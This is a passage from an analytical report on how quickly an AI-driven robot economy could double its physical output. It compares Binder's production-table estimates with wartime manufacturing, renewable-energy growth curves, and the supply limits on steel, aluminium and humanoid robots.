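| Part 1 | 398 industries, robots and computing priced, emergency utilization, no delays | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Part 2 | The same with 71 industries | 0.71 | 12 months |
| Part 1 | 398 industries, with delays and extra mining costs | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Part 3 | No offices or other provision for human workers, shorter delays | 0.88 | 9 months |
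| Part 3 | All four changes in methods, shorter delays | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| Part 3 | Methods from five different years, plus three of the changes | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

All the Part 3 rates in the table are for emergency utilization. They assume that AI eliminates the time spent on permits and shortens building times to the fastest achieved so far. They also leave out the extra cost of mining poorer deposits.

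The lower Part 3 rates have better support than the higher ones. Binder is most confident about dropping what only human workers need, and that change alone gives a rate of 0.88. The estimates of how much lighter each type of equipment could be come from the AI model Claude, not from measurements. The highest rates also mix methods from different decades, which he could do for only 97 of the 398 industries because the other products have changed too much or lack comparable data. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* considers technology that nobody has yet used at scale.

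Doubling in one year, as in the reference case, requires a continuous growth rate of 0.69 per year, which falls between the two main results of Part 1, 0.59 and 0.95. A robot economy could grow this fast with 2017 methods, but only if it ran its plants nearly non-stop and reinvested almost everything. The growth figure in *AI 2027* implies a doubling time of seven to eight months, or a rate of about 1.1. That is faster than the rate calculated in Part 1 with delays included, even for plants running 168 hours a week, so it would require changes in production methods like those in Part 3.

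### Weak points of the method

Holding technology fixed makes the results conservative in one respect, since an economy with millions of superintelligent AIs would surely find better methods. But the calculation assumes robots and AI systems that can do every job in mining, manufacturing and construction, and no such systems exist yet. Binder tests how the results change if these systems are expensive, but not if they don't work well enough.

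The tables record dollars instead of tonnes. Changing the price of every product would leave the growth rate the same, but grouping different goods into one industry can change it. Binder's sensitivity test, for example, puts nickel, copper, lead and zinc mines in one row, although their deposits differ a great deal. Coarser tables have so far given lower rates. With 45 industries, the American rate under free labour and normal working hours is 0.54 instead of 0.61. Finer tables might therefore raise the estimate further. The 398-industry version is less detailed than it looks, because its figures for buildings and equipment cover only about 70 industries.

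Averaging industries together can also hide a shortage of a single part. The calculation treats the robot industry as a blend of 40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment. It has no separate input for precision reducers, which would limit robot production at the start of the reference case, so it assumes that reducer factories can expand along with the rest of the machinery industry. The modelled economy does not trade, so anything that American industry now imports has to come from domestic plants using American methods.

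Tables for other countries suggest that the results are not peculiar to the United States. Using the 45-industry version with free labour, Binder finds growth rates from 0.39 a year for Germany (doubling in 1.8 years) to 0.68 for France (1.0 years). He sets aside higher rates for Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems in the data. The averages and the treatment of trade are the same for every country, however, so comparing countries cannot reveal errors from either source.

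### The economists' case for slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. In 2024, the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI can do profitably by the savings on each task. Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for a decade. Acemoglu's estimate is about gradual automation of some tasks, so it does not contradict a calculation that starts with all tasks automated.

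Growth theory allows for very fast growth under full automation. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, while automating research alone might not. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* therefore treats the standard forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen. Binder concedes that this prediction may be right but regards it as a claim about technology rather than economics.

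Another reason to expect slow growth is cost disease, the tendency of services that still need people to become more expensive as manufactured goods become cheaper. People then spend more of their income on childcare, concerts and other things that machines don't provide, so GDP grows more slowly than factory output. Binder accepts this, but replies that it does not stop physical output from doubling. Someone who expects slow GDP growth could therefore still accept his growth rates for factories and power plants.

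Some economists also argue that new ideas are getting harder to find, so growth should slow even if more researchers look for them, but Binder's calculation assumes no new ideas. An economy that can manufacture its own workers grows by making more of them, whereas today's economy has to make a limited number of people more productive.

Tasks that machines cannot do are a more serious difficulty, because they might be in the supply chain itself. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, before labour ran short. In the reference case, production would reach that limit in the spring of 2033. If people still had to do a quarter of the tasks, production could grow only fourfold, and would reach that limit at the end of 2030. These dates also assume that people can retrain and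 move to where the work is. Binder expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by the time the limit matters, but his tables can't support that forecast.

Demand for goods could support more than three doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. Growth beyond that would depend on new wants, military competition or AI systems building factories for their own purposes.

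Companies and governments could also delay the process. Binder thinks slow adoption would delay it by a few years at worst, which matters little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A few years matter more in a scenario with dates, because each year of delay halves the output forecast for any given date.

On regulation, Binder argues that any country that allowed the robots would become so much richer than the others that some country would allow them. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and the person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That is a fair description of the growth rates, which come from production data, whereas the claim that some country would go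 ahead is a judgement about politics. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan includes treaty limits on robot production, and so assumes that governments can enforce the kind of restraint that Binder expects to fail.

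## Choosing historical growth rates to compare with

Recorded industrial growth rates differ so much that a forecaster can make a yearly doubling of output look easy or impossible by choosing which industry to cite. American shipyards delivered about seven times as much merchant tonnage in 1942 as in 1941. World lithium output, which also grew unusually fast, doubled only about every five and a half years on average between 1994 and 2025.

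### American war production

The table gives the rounded yearly output of four products in the American war economy, the model for the factory conversions in *AI 2027*. Deadweight tons measure the weight a ship can carry.

| Year | Military aircraft | Merchant ships (million deadweight tons) | Aluminium (thousand tonnes) | Synthetic rubber (thousand tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,100 | 0.3 | 148 | 2 |
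| 1940 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 187 | 3 |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 1.2 | 280 | 8 |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 8.1 | 473 | 22 |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 19.2 | 835 | 230 |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 16.3 | 704 | 750 |

In 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. Critics ridiculed the goal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but by 1944 factories were making almost twice that many. Later planes were also bigger, so output rose even more by weight, about 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, or a doubling every ten months. Ship deliveries doubled about every eight months until their peak in 1943, and synthetic rubber output doubled about every seven months through 1944.

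Aluminium output grew much more slowly. It rose 5.6-fold in four years, doubling about every 19 months on average, and did not double in any single year. Aluminium is the best of the four precedents for metals, because smelters need ore and a great deal of electricity, and the United States already had an aluminium industry of some size. Synthetic rubber is also a bulk material, but its production started from almost nothing and mostly replaced natural rubber from Asia after Japan cut off the supply, so Americans had little or no more rubber to use in 1944 than in 1941.

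Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that conversion would be five times faster than in the war, though they say they are very uncertain. At that speed, the 64-fold rise in aircraft output would have taken one year. Robot makers that produced 190,000 machines a year at the end of 2027 could then reach 12 million a year at the end of 2028, the starting point of the reference case. The reference case then has a doubling time of one year, which is slightly slower than the wartime pace for aircraft. But the aircraft industry kept up that pace for only five years, while the reference case runs for seven.

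Twelve million robots at 80 kg each would also weigh about as much as all the airframes built during the war, which the Aerospace Industries Association puts at more than two billion pounds, or about 900,000 tonnes. Robot makers would have to produce that weight in one year. This would be less difficult now than in 1940, since car factories produce about 150 times that weight every year.

### Converted plants and new plants

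The share of this output that came from converted factories depends on whether one counts by who did the work or by which buildings it was done in. Car makers built about 56 per cent of the more than 800,000 aircraft engines. Subcontractors and licensees, many of them from other industries, produced about half of the total weight of aircraft, up from a tenth in 1940. Counting by who did the work, conversion accounts for at most about half of the output.

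Measured by buildings, its share is much smaller. Floor space for making aircraft engines grew from 1.7 million to 75 million square feet. By the end of the war the federal government owned about 90 per cent of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity, mostly in plants it had paid for since 1940. Pre-war plants, converted private plants and private extensions together made up the remaining tenth or so, although this figure probably misses many parts makers. Synthetic rubber came almost entirely from new plants, and most of the extra ships and aluminium came from new yards and smelters.

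Conversion also required new tools and, in some cases, new factories. When Ford began making aircraft engines, it already had only a tenth of the tools it needed. Despite Ford's experience making cars, its new bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, produced almost nothing for two years. It then built 5,476 B-24 bombers in 1944 and 1945, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

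The boom also began before the United States entered the war in December 1941. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, British and French money in 1939 and 1940 brought the production peak forward by as much as a year. In 1941 the government also gave Ford, Chrysler and Hudson $11 million of educational orders, contracts that taught companies how to make weapons, to prepare them for building heavy bombers. Most American warplanes took two or three years from the start of design to the fifth plane, and usually more than another year to the 500th. A scenario that assumes the growth of 1942 should therefore also include preparations like those of 1938 to 1941, or explain why AI could skip them.

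### Matching the precedent to the claim

Small industries can grow much faster than large ones because they can take workers and materials from the rest of the economy. Before the war, American aircraft output was worth about a quarter as much as American can output. While aircraft output doubled every ten months, American manufacturing as a whole tripled between 1938 and 1943, doubling about every three years. Even that rate is inflated, because 1938 was a recession year. Aircraft are a reasonable precedent for the robots-only count, where a new product gets priority over everything else for resources. The whole-economy count needs a precedent such as total manufacturing, because there is no larger economy to draw on.

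The length of the record also matters. Ship deliveries rose sevenfold in 1942 but fell by 15 per cent in 1944. Growth in one exceptional year can show that a scenario's first year is possible, but the reference case requires seven consecutive doublings.

Growth is also easier for one country than for the whole world, because a country can import ore and machines while it expands, as China did during its steel boom. China has at times doubled its economy in less than a decade, as Kokotajlo and Lifland note, while the world economy takes about twenty years. National growth rates are the better comparison for the early special economic zones, which trade with everyone else, and world growth rates are better for the robot economy once it has grown too large for the rest of the world to supply.

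### S-shaped growth

New products rarely grow at the same rate for long. At first only a few buyers accept the high price and poor reliability. Growth speeds up as costs fall, and slows again when most customers have the product or the best sites are taken. This produces an S-shaped curve. *Transmission grid extensions during the build-up of a fully renewable pan-European electricity* (2013) lists canals, railways, roads, electrification, refrigerators and dishwashers among the technologies whose spread such curves have described well.

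The usual equation for the curve is the logistic function:

C(t) = Cmax / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here C is the amount in use at time t, Cmax is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when C reaches half the ceiling, and k is the continuous growth rate at the start. The growth rate at any later time is k(1 − C/Cmax). An industry that starts by growing 39 per cent a year therefore grows about 18 per cent a year when it is halfway to its ceiling, which is also when it adds the most each year.

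*Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to estimate how fast the world could build electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water and electricity. It takes its early growth rates from wind and solar power between 1995 and 2010, when both grew fastest in percentage terms. The average was 39 per cent a year worldwide (doubling every 2.1 years) and 50 per cent in the European Union (doubling every 1.7 years).

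They then fitted curves to 11 unusually fast cases, including American wartime aircraft and ships, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail, and smartphones. The average early growth rate was 126 per cent a year, excluding COVID-19 vaccinations as an outlier. A few American wartime programmes pull this average up. Apart from those programmes and the vaccinations, none of the cases grew fast enough to double every year.

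Their result depended almost entirely on the choice of precedent. The European Union had a 0.2 per cent chance of reaching its target of 100 GW of electrolysers by 2030 if capacity grew like wind and solar, and a 49 per cent chance if it grew like the unusual cases. The same researchers write in Carbon Brief's *Can green hydrogen grow fast enough for 1.5C?* that no energy technology has sustained the yearly doubling of capacity that such targets need.

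Announced plans are a poor substitute for records of output because much of the planned capacity may not be built on time. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt) tracked 190 hydrogen projects over three years and found that developers finished only 7 per cent of the capacity announced for 2023 on schedule.

*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) measures growth as the share of a country's total electricity supply that a technology adds in its best year. Their Breakthrough Institute summary, *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, covers the 60 largest electricity markets. The maximum averaged 0.8 per cent of supply a year for onshore wind and 0.6 per cent for solar. Ireland reached 2.6 per cent with wind and Chile 1.8 per cent with solar, but large countries rarely exceeded 1.5 per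 cent for wind or 1.1 per cent for solar. Countries that adopted the technologies later did not grow faster, probably because whatever had delayed them also slowed their growth.

Solar has since passed these rates. In 2025 it added 636 TWh worldwide, which was 2 per cent of world electricity demand and almost twice the best rate that Cherp and colleagues found in a large country. Odenweller and colleagues warn that fitting a curve during a temporary slowdown can wrongly suggest that growth is nearing a ceiling, and *Beyond 2050* (2025) notes that the International Energy Agency's scenarios consistently underestimated the growth of solar. The fastest rate on record is therefore a poor guide to the fastest rate possible. Even so, doubling the whole economy in a year would mean adding as much electricity as the world now produces, 50 times what solar added in 2025.

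Researchers also disagree about whether small, standardised products spread faster than large, complicated ones. Wilson, Grubler and co-authors argued in *Science* in 2020 that "granular" technologies such as solar panels grow faster than "lumpy" ones such as nuclear plants. Cherp and colleagues did not find that solar generation grew faster than wind, although solar panels are much smaller than turbines. If Wilson and Grubler are right, robots would spread faster than the mines and smelters that supply them.

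The limit on a technology's growth can change when people find new uses for it. In 2025 Vernon, who runs a heat-storage company, expected solar installations to saturate electricity grids soon and then stall unless engineers developed new ways to use the power, such as storage and industrial heating. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion. A robot economy would use much of its own output, so a shortage of customers would be less likely to slow it than a shortage of materials or building capacity.

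### Whether precedents apply to superintelligence

Many wartime delays were problems of planning and learning. A hundred days after Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year, the government had ordered 343. Ford found drawings for only about 80 per cent of the B-24 and redrew the whole plane. Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labour to assemble a B-17 in 1941 and under 20,000 in 1944, largely because its workers and engineers had learned how to do it. Superintelligent AI could plausibly remove most of these delays, and robots would relieve the shortage of workers that held back production late in the war. Binder adds that robots would not have to work at stations designed for human hands, since engineers could mount a tool directly on a robot's arm.

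Good planning alone is not enough for a fivefold speed-up, though. If physical steps that nobody could shorten had taken up a fifth of the wartime schedule, removing every other delay would have made the process five times faster. If they had taken up more, even perfect managers would have fallen short of Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess.

Greater intelligence cannot reduce some physical requirements. Making aluminium from its oxide takes at least about 6 kWh of electricity per kilogram, and modern smelters use roughly 13 to 14, so even a perfect smelter would save only about half the electricity. Processing times are more flexible. Engineers usually rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, but makers of precast concrete already heat it so that they can lift the pieces after about a day.

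These curing times matter little if the economy doubles once a year. Under Binder's formula for construction delays, a 28-day wait before any new capital could be used would lengthen a doubling time of 10.4 months to 11 months, and one of 25 days to about 40 days. Curing times are thus a weak objection to the reference case, but a serious one to Forethought's suggestion that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks, unless a new technology replaces today's materials.

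It is harder to estimate how fast more mines, furnaces and power plants can be built. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a sceptical position in which factory construction and regulation slow automation, so AI takes decades to spread through the economy. One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects that going from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots will take 10 to 20 years. He compares this with Waymo, which has working driverless cars but still needs years to build up its fleet. In the reference case, the total number of robots passes 100 million in late 2031 and a billion in late 2034, the latter under six years after production reaches a million a month.

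Waymo's experience is weak evidence about factories run by superintelligent AI, because people still manage its expansion and approve its cars. The aluminium record is more informative, since the government paid for the smelters and gave them priority. Doubling in 12 months instead of 19 would require expansion 1.6 times as fast, much less than the fivefold guess. But American output in 1939 was hundreds of times smaller than world output is now, and the smelters could draw on power and workers from a much larger economy. Precedents therefore do not rule out a yearly doubling, but the burden of proof is on anyone who expects it in every industry at once for seven years.

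### The crossing-time formula

A historical growth rate becomes useful once it gives a date. Suppose the robot economy's yearly demand for an input starts at D and doubles every T years, while the world's yearly supply starts at S and grows by a fraction g each year. After t years, demand is D·2^(t/T) and supply is S·(1 + g)^t. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time at which the robot economy would need the whole supply:

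t = ln(S/D) / (ln 2/T − ln(1 + g))

Suppose demand starts at 0.1 per cent of supply and doubles every year, while supply grows by 5 per cent a year. Then S/D is 1,000, its natural logarithm is 6.91, and the denominator is 0.693 − 0.049 = 0.644. Demand therefore overtakes supply after 10.7 years, which is the autumn of 2039 if counted from the end of 2028. If demand instead starts at 5 per cent of supply, S/D is 20, its logarithm is 3.00, and demand overtakes supply after about 4.7 years, in the summer of 2033.

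The table shows how the result changes with other growth rates.

| Supply growth per year | Doubling time of demand | Crossing if D is 0.1% of S | Crossing if D is 5% of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 10.0 years | 4.3 years |
| 5% | 1 year | 10.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 39%, as for wind and solar from 1995 to 2010 | 1 year | 19.0 years | 8.2 years |
| 54%, as for American aluminium from 1939 to 1943 | 1 year | 26.4 years | 11.5 years |
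| 5% | 2 years | 23.2 years | 10.1 years |

Ordinary supply growth delays the crossing by at most eight or nine months compared with no growth. Much faster growth delays it by years, but only if it lasts. Supply growing by 39 per cent a year for 19 years would end up more than 500 times as large as it began, and S-shaped growth would normally have flattened long before that. An error in D has a moderate effect. With yearly doubling and 5 per cent supply growth, a tenfold error moves the crossing by about 3.6 years.

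If demand doubles no faster than supply, the denominator is zero or negative and demand never overtakes supply. Otherwise, the formula gives the latest possible date, because it assumes the robot economy can take the entire supply. Shortages would begin earlier. If other users keep consuming as much as they do now, only new supply is available for growth. In that case, if demand starts at 0.1 per cent of supply, its growth exceeds the new supply after about 9.1 years, instead of 10.7. If demand starts at 5 per cent, this takes exactly one year, because the first doubling of demand and a year's growth in supply each add 5 per cent of the original supply.

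## Steel, aluminium and the mass of robots and factories

The starting demand for steel and aluminium in the crossing-time formula depends on how many robots the factories build, how much metal each robot contains, and whether the mills, power plants and buildings that support the robots also have to double.

### Robots produced today

Industrial robots are typically jointed arms that weld, lift or assemble parts from a fixed spot. Factories installed just over 600,000 in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China accounted for 354,000. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That is growth of about 7 per cent a year, a rate that would double annual installations every ten years. Shipments of professional service robots, such as machines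 that move goods around warehouses, are growing faster. They rose 24 per cent in 2025 to almost 250,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026).

Humanoids are far rarer, but their numbers are growing much faster. Denain and Rivière, who work with the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate that the world produced about 16,000 in 2025. The market research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). Counts for the first half of 2026 differ more. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 worldwide from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. The highest count is about 1.6 times the lowest, a gap equal to roughly four months of growth at the present pace.

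That growth rate comes from the same firms' counts. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2025 and 19,100 in the first half of 2026, so shipments doubled about every six months. Counterpoint Research (2026) also found nearly a fourfold rise. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), gives Counterpoint's third-quarter count as over 16,000, which brought the total for the year past 38,000.

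The third-quarter figure is equivalent to 64,000 robots a year. The reference case has 12 million a year at the end of 2028, about 190 times as many. If all of them were humanoids, output would have to double about every four months until then. If it kept doubling every six months, as it has recently, it would reach 12 million in the summer of 2030. The market researchers expect much less. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million humanoids a year by 2030, and Omdia thinks shipments could pass a million in the early 2030s.

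Even the recent pace may not last, because few buyers use humanoids for production. Most of the third-quarter growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places, and Counterpoint describes manufacturing and warehouse work as still at the proof-of-concept stage. Makers' targets have also been unreliable. Tesla planned to build 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. By Omdia's count, Tesla shipped a few hundred at most in 2025.

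### What the Epoch AI study found

Binder cites a study by Denain and Rivière to support his forecast of the number of robots. He reports that they find 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030, and doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature types of robot. Both figures depend on a sudden jump in demand, and the doubling times are hypothetical. Production of robotic arms, the most mature type, currently doubles about every eight years.

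Denain and Rivière derived the shorter doubling times by comparing how fast output grew before and after historical jumps in demand. American fighter production, for example, had been growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and then grew 2.8-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of robotic arms now grows about 1.09-fold a year. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives 2.4-fold growth a year, or a doubling time of roughly ten months. This estimate assumes that robot makers would respond to new demand as arms makers once did.

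They estimate output in 2030 by supposing that robots become very useful at the end of 2027. If production then grew as it did in the historical surges, it would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. After considering what could hold production back, they lower these numbers. They judge that 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. The 15 million in Binder's range is the most they think an expanded supply of precision reducers could support.

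The main reasons for the lower estimate are gear reducers and the time needed to open factories. If funding is unlimited, a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although a company can refit an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Much of 2028 would therefore go into building factories. Workers would be easier to find, since factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

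In the reference case, production reaches 48 million a year at the end of 2030, about five to ten times the plausible range. With output doubling every year, that is a lead of two to three years. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, so superintelligent planners could expand production faster. The scenario could also reach the target with fewer humanoids, since the robots in *AI 2027* include vehicles and assembly-line equipment. But the gap shows how much the scenario relies on AI to speed up factories and parts suppliers before metal runs short.

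### What a humanoid is made of

The average humanoid robot weighs about 60 kg, according to Adamas Intelligence, a critical minerals research firm. The table compares that weight with a breakdown by material from the commodity consultancy CRU. CRU does not list steel separately, so the last row is what remains of the 60 kg.

| Material | Mass per robot | Share of 60 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium, mostly in the frame | 17–25 kg | 28–42% |
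| Copper, in actuators and wiring | 4–8 kg | 7–13% |
| Battery metals (lithium, nickel, cobalt) | 4–8 kg | 7–13% |
| Rare earths, in motor magnets | 1–2 kg | 2–3% |
| Steel, plastics and everything else | 17–34 kg | 28–57% |

These are an analyst's estimates, not measurements from a dismantled robot, but other figures roughly agree with them. Argus Media reports that a humanoid needs 3.5 to 4 kg of rare earth magnets, which are about 30 per cent rare earths by weight and so contain a little over 1 kg of these metals. Industry Europe quotes an estimate by the research firm IDTechEx that actuators, the units that move the joints, make up 56 per cent of a humanoid's weight, or 34 kg of a 60 kg robot. Much of the steel must be in the actuators, because gears, bearings and screws have to be hard and motors need magnetic steel in their cores.

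Smaller robots contain much less metal. The G1, a popular model from the Chinese company Unitree, weighs 35 kg with its battery and consists mainly of aluminium alloy and engineering plastic, according to RoboStore's *Unitree G1 Robotic Humanoid*. Using the 80 kg from the weights in the reference case would raise every figure below by a third, but with yearly doubling, this would bring a shortage forward by only about five months.

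### The robots-only count

World output in 2025 was about 1,850 million tonnes of crude steel and about 74 million tonnes of primary aluminium, which is made from ore instead of scrap. Twelve million robots at 60 kg each weigh 0.72 million tonnes. The table counts the whole weight as steel, which overstates steel demand, and also counts 21 kg of aluminium per robot, the middle of CRU's range.

| End of | Doublings | Robots per year | Total weight | Share of 2025 steel output | Aluminium needed | Share of 2025 aluminium output |
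|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 12 million | 0.72 million tonnes | 0.04% | 0.25 million tonnes | 0.3% |
| 2031 | 3 | 96 million | 5.8 million tonnes | 0.3% | 2 million tonnes | 3% |
| 2034 | 6 | 770 million | 46 million tonnes | 2.5% | 16 million tonnes | 22% |
| 2036 | 8 | 3.1 billion | 184 million tonnes | 10% | 65 million tonnes | 87% |
| 2038 | 10 | 12.3 billion | 737 million tonnes | 40% | 258 million tonnes | 350% |

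Steel output fell by about 2 per cent in 2025. The robots made in a year would first weigh as much as that decline in 2034, after more than five doublings. After ten doublings they would weigh 40 per cent as much as today's annual steel output, but by then factories would be making more than one robot a year for every person alive.

Aluminium would run short sooner than steel, because robots contain about as much of each and the world makes 25 times as much steel. If aluminium output kept growing at about 4.5 per cent a year, its average since 2000, the crossing-time formula implies that robot production would use all of it after 8.8 years, in the autumn of 2037. CRU forecasts that robot production will peak at 400 million a year in 2050, which would need about 10 million tonnes of aluminium. The reference case passes 400 million robots a year in early 2034. Designers could respond by using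 more steel or plastic in the frames, though this would add some weight.

Adamas Intelligence uses similar numbers to argue that robots face a serious shortage of metal. It multiplies 10 billion robots, a figure that Elon Musk has suggested for 2040, by 60 kg to get 600 million tonnes, and compares this with combined yearly output of less than 30 million tonnes for copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and rare earths. This exaggerates the problem, because those materials make up perhaps a quarter of a robot's weight and factories would build the 10 billion robots over many years. According to Rocking Robots, a study in *Chem Circularity* estimated the demand for 18 materials if factories made 1 million or 10 million robots or drones a year. The researchers found manageable pressure on most of the materials, and the greatest risk for neodymium and praseodymium, the rare earths used in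 magnets.

### Steel and cement in the factories

The robots-only count also includes assembly plants, which need more steel than the robots do. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, almost the same as the rate for cars. Each robot added to yearly output therefore requires about one more square metre of floor.

A single-storey factory hall might take 100 kg of steel per square metre, including floor reinforcement. Its floor slab and foundations might take 0.4 to 0.5 cubic metres of concrete per square metre, containing about 150 kg of cement. These are round figures for illustration, and heavy industrial buildings need more. During 2029, when production rises from 12 to 24 million robots a year, the new floor space would take 1.2 million tonnes of steel and 1.9 million tonnes of cement. The 17 million robots built that year would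 weigh about 1 million tonnes, perhaps less than half of it steel.

Including the buildings therefore roughly doubles the tonnage, so demand reaches any given share of steel output about a year earlier. The 1.9 million tonnes of cement is only about 0.05 per cent of the roughly 4 billion tonnes the world makes each year. The machine tools inside the factories would add little, even on a generous estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that Tesla's Shanghai plant weighs as much per square metre as the Empire State Building. If robot factories did too, and all of that weight were steel, the floor space added in 2029 would take 16 million tonnes, or less than 1 per cent of world steel output.

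### The whole-economy count

Demand is far larger if mines, mills, power plants and buildings have to double too. Estimates of the amount of material in use are less exact than output statistics, because researchers have to estimate how long bridges, cars and pipes last. Roughly 33 billion tonnes of steel are in use, about four tonnes per person. The aluminium industry estimates that about 1.1 billion tonnes of aluminium are still in use, about three-quarters of all the aluminium ever produced. The world has produced more than 100 billion tonnes of cement, mostly since 1990, and most of it is still in structures.

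| Material | World output in 2025 | In-use stock | Years of output needed to double the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1.85 billion tonnes | About 33 billion tonnes | 18 |
| Aluminium (primary) | 74 million tonnes | About 1.1 billion tonnes | 15 |
| Cement | About 4 billion tonnes | More than 100 billion tonnes | More than 25 |

The doubling time for steel is too short in one respect, because crude steel output includes metal from melted scrap, much of which only replaces steel that has gone out of use. Furnaces produce about 1.5 billion tonnes of new iron a year, and at that rate doubling the stock would take 22 years. The estimate is also too long in that it counts all steel, when roughly half goes into buildings and infrastructure and a fast-growing robot economy would need few new houses or shops. If only half the stock had to double, crude steel output could supply the extra metal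 in nine years.

An error of that size matters less than it seems, because halving the requirement reduces the necessary growth in output by only one doubling. For the steel stock to double in one year, output would have to rise 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. If only half the stock had to double, output would still have to rise ninefold, or 3.2 doublings.

Ore does not limit the first doublings. USGS estimates that iron ore reserves contain about 88 billion tonnes of iron, enough to double the steel stock once but not twice, which would take 99 billion. Identified resources contain more than 230 billion, about enough for three doublings. Iron makes up about 5 per cent of the Earth's crust, so its reserves, like those of copper, would probably grow with demand. Aluminium is even more common in the crust than iron, and ordinary clay contains it.

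Energy is a bigger problem than ore. Blast furnaces use about 0.8 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel, so making 33 billion tonnes this way would take about 26 billion tonnes of coal, nearly three years of current world production. Smelting aluminium takes about 15 MWh of electricity per tonne, including the smelter's supporting equipment. At that rate, today's smelters use about 1,100 TWh a year, or 3.5 per cent of world electricity demand. Doubling the aluminium stock in one year would take 16,500 TWh, half of the electricity the world used in 2025. Copper shortages could increase the electricity needed, because aluminium is the usual substitute for copper in power lines and many motors.

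Smelters also need a steady supply of electricity. A plant making a million tonnes a year draws about 1.7 GW around the clock, and if the power fails for more than a few hours, the molten metal can freeze in the cells and ruin them. Solar panels could run a smelter only with large batteries or another source of power at night.

### How fast mills and smelters have grown

China's expansion of steel and aluminium production since 2000 is the largest in the history of either metal. Its steel output rose from about 128 million tonnes in 2000 to 490 million in 2007 and peaked at 1,065 million in 2020. It has since fallen to about 960 million, a little over half the world total. The table gives the doubling times for several periods and how long an 18-fold rise in output would take at the same pace.

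| Record | Growth | Doubling time | Time for an 18-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| World steel, 2000–2025 | 2.2-fold | 22 years | 93 years |
| Chinese steel, 2000–2020 | 8.3-fold | 6.5 years | 27 years |
| Chinese steel, 2000–2007 | 3.8-fold | 3.6 years | 15 years |
| World primary aluminium, 2000–2025 | 3-fold | 16 years | 65 years |
| Chinese primary aluminium, 2000–2010 | 5.8-fold | 4 years | 16 years |
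| American aluminium, 1939–1943 | 5.6-fold | 19 months | 6.6 years |

None of these industries doubled its output every year, even when it was small. China's steel mills would have had to grow 3.6 times faster than in their best period to double output every year. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superintelligence would make factory conversions five times faster, which would be enough if the same speed-up applied to new mills. But China started with 15 per cent of world steel output and could import ore from Australia and Brazil, whose mines had room to expand. A robot economy that needed 18 times today's steel would also need many more mines, ships and ports.

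Construction time is the most direct obstacle. Big River Steel's mill in Arkansas, which melts scrap in electric furnaces, took a little over two years from groundbreaking in 2014 to its first steel at the end of 2016. Large integrated works, which make iron from ore, and aluminium smelters outside China also usually take two to three years, and often longer with permitting.

If steel demand doubles every year and a mill takes two years to build, capacity must quadruple during construction, so the mills being built at any moment must have three times the capacity of all the mills in operation. Building them would use a large part of the steel that existing mills produce. If AI planners and robot crews cut the construction time to six months, the mills under construction would need only about 40 per cent of the capacity in operation. Fast construction therefore matters much more than new ore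 in a scenario where steel demand doubles every year.

### Idle capacity

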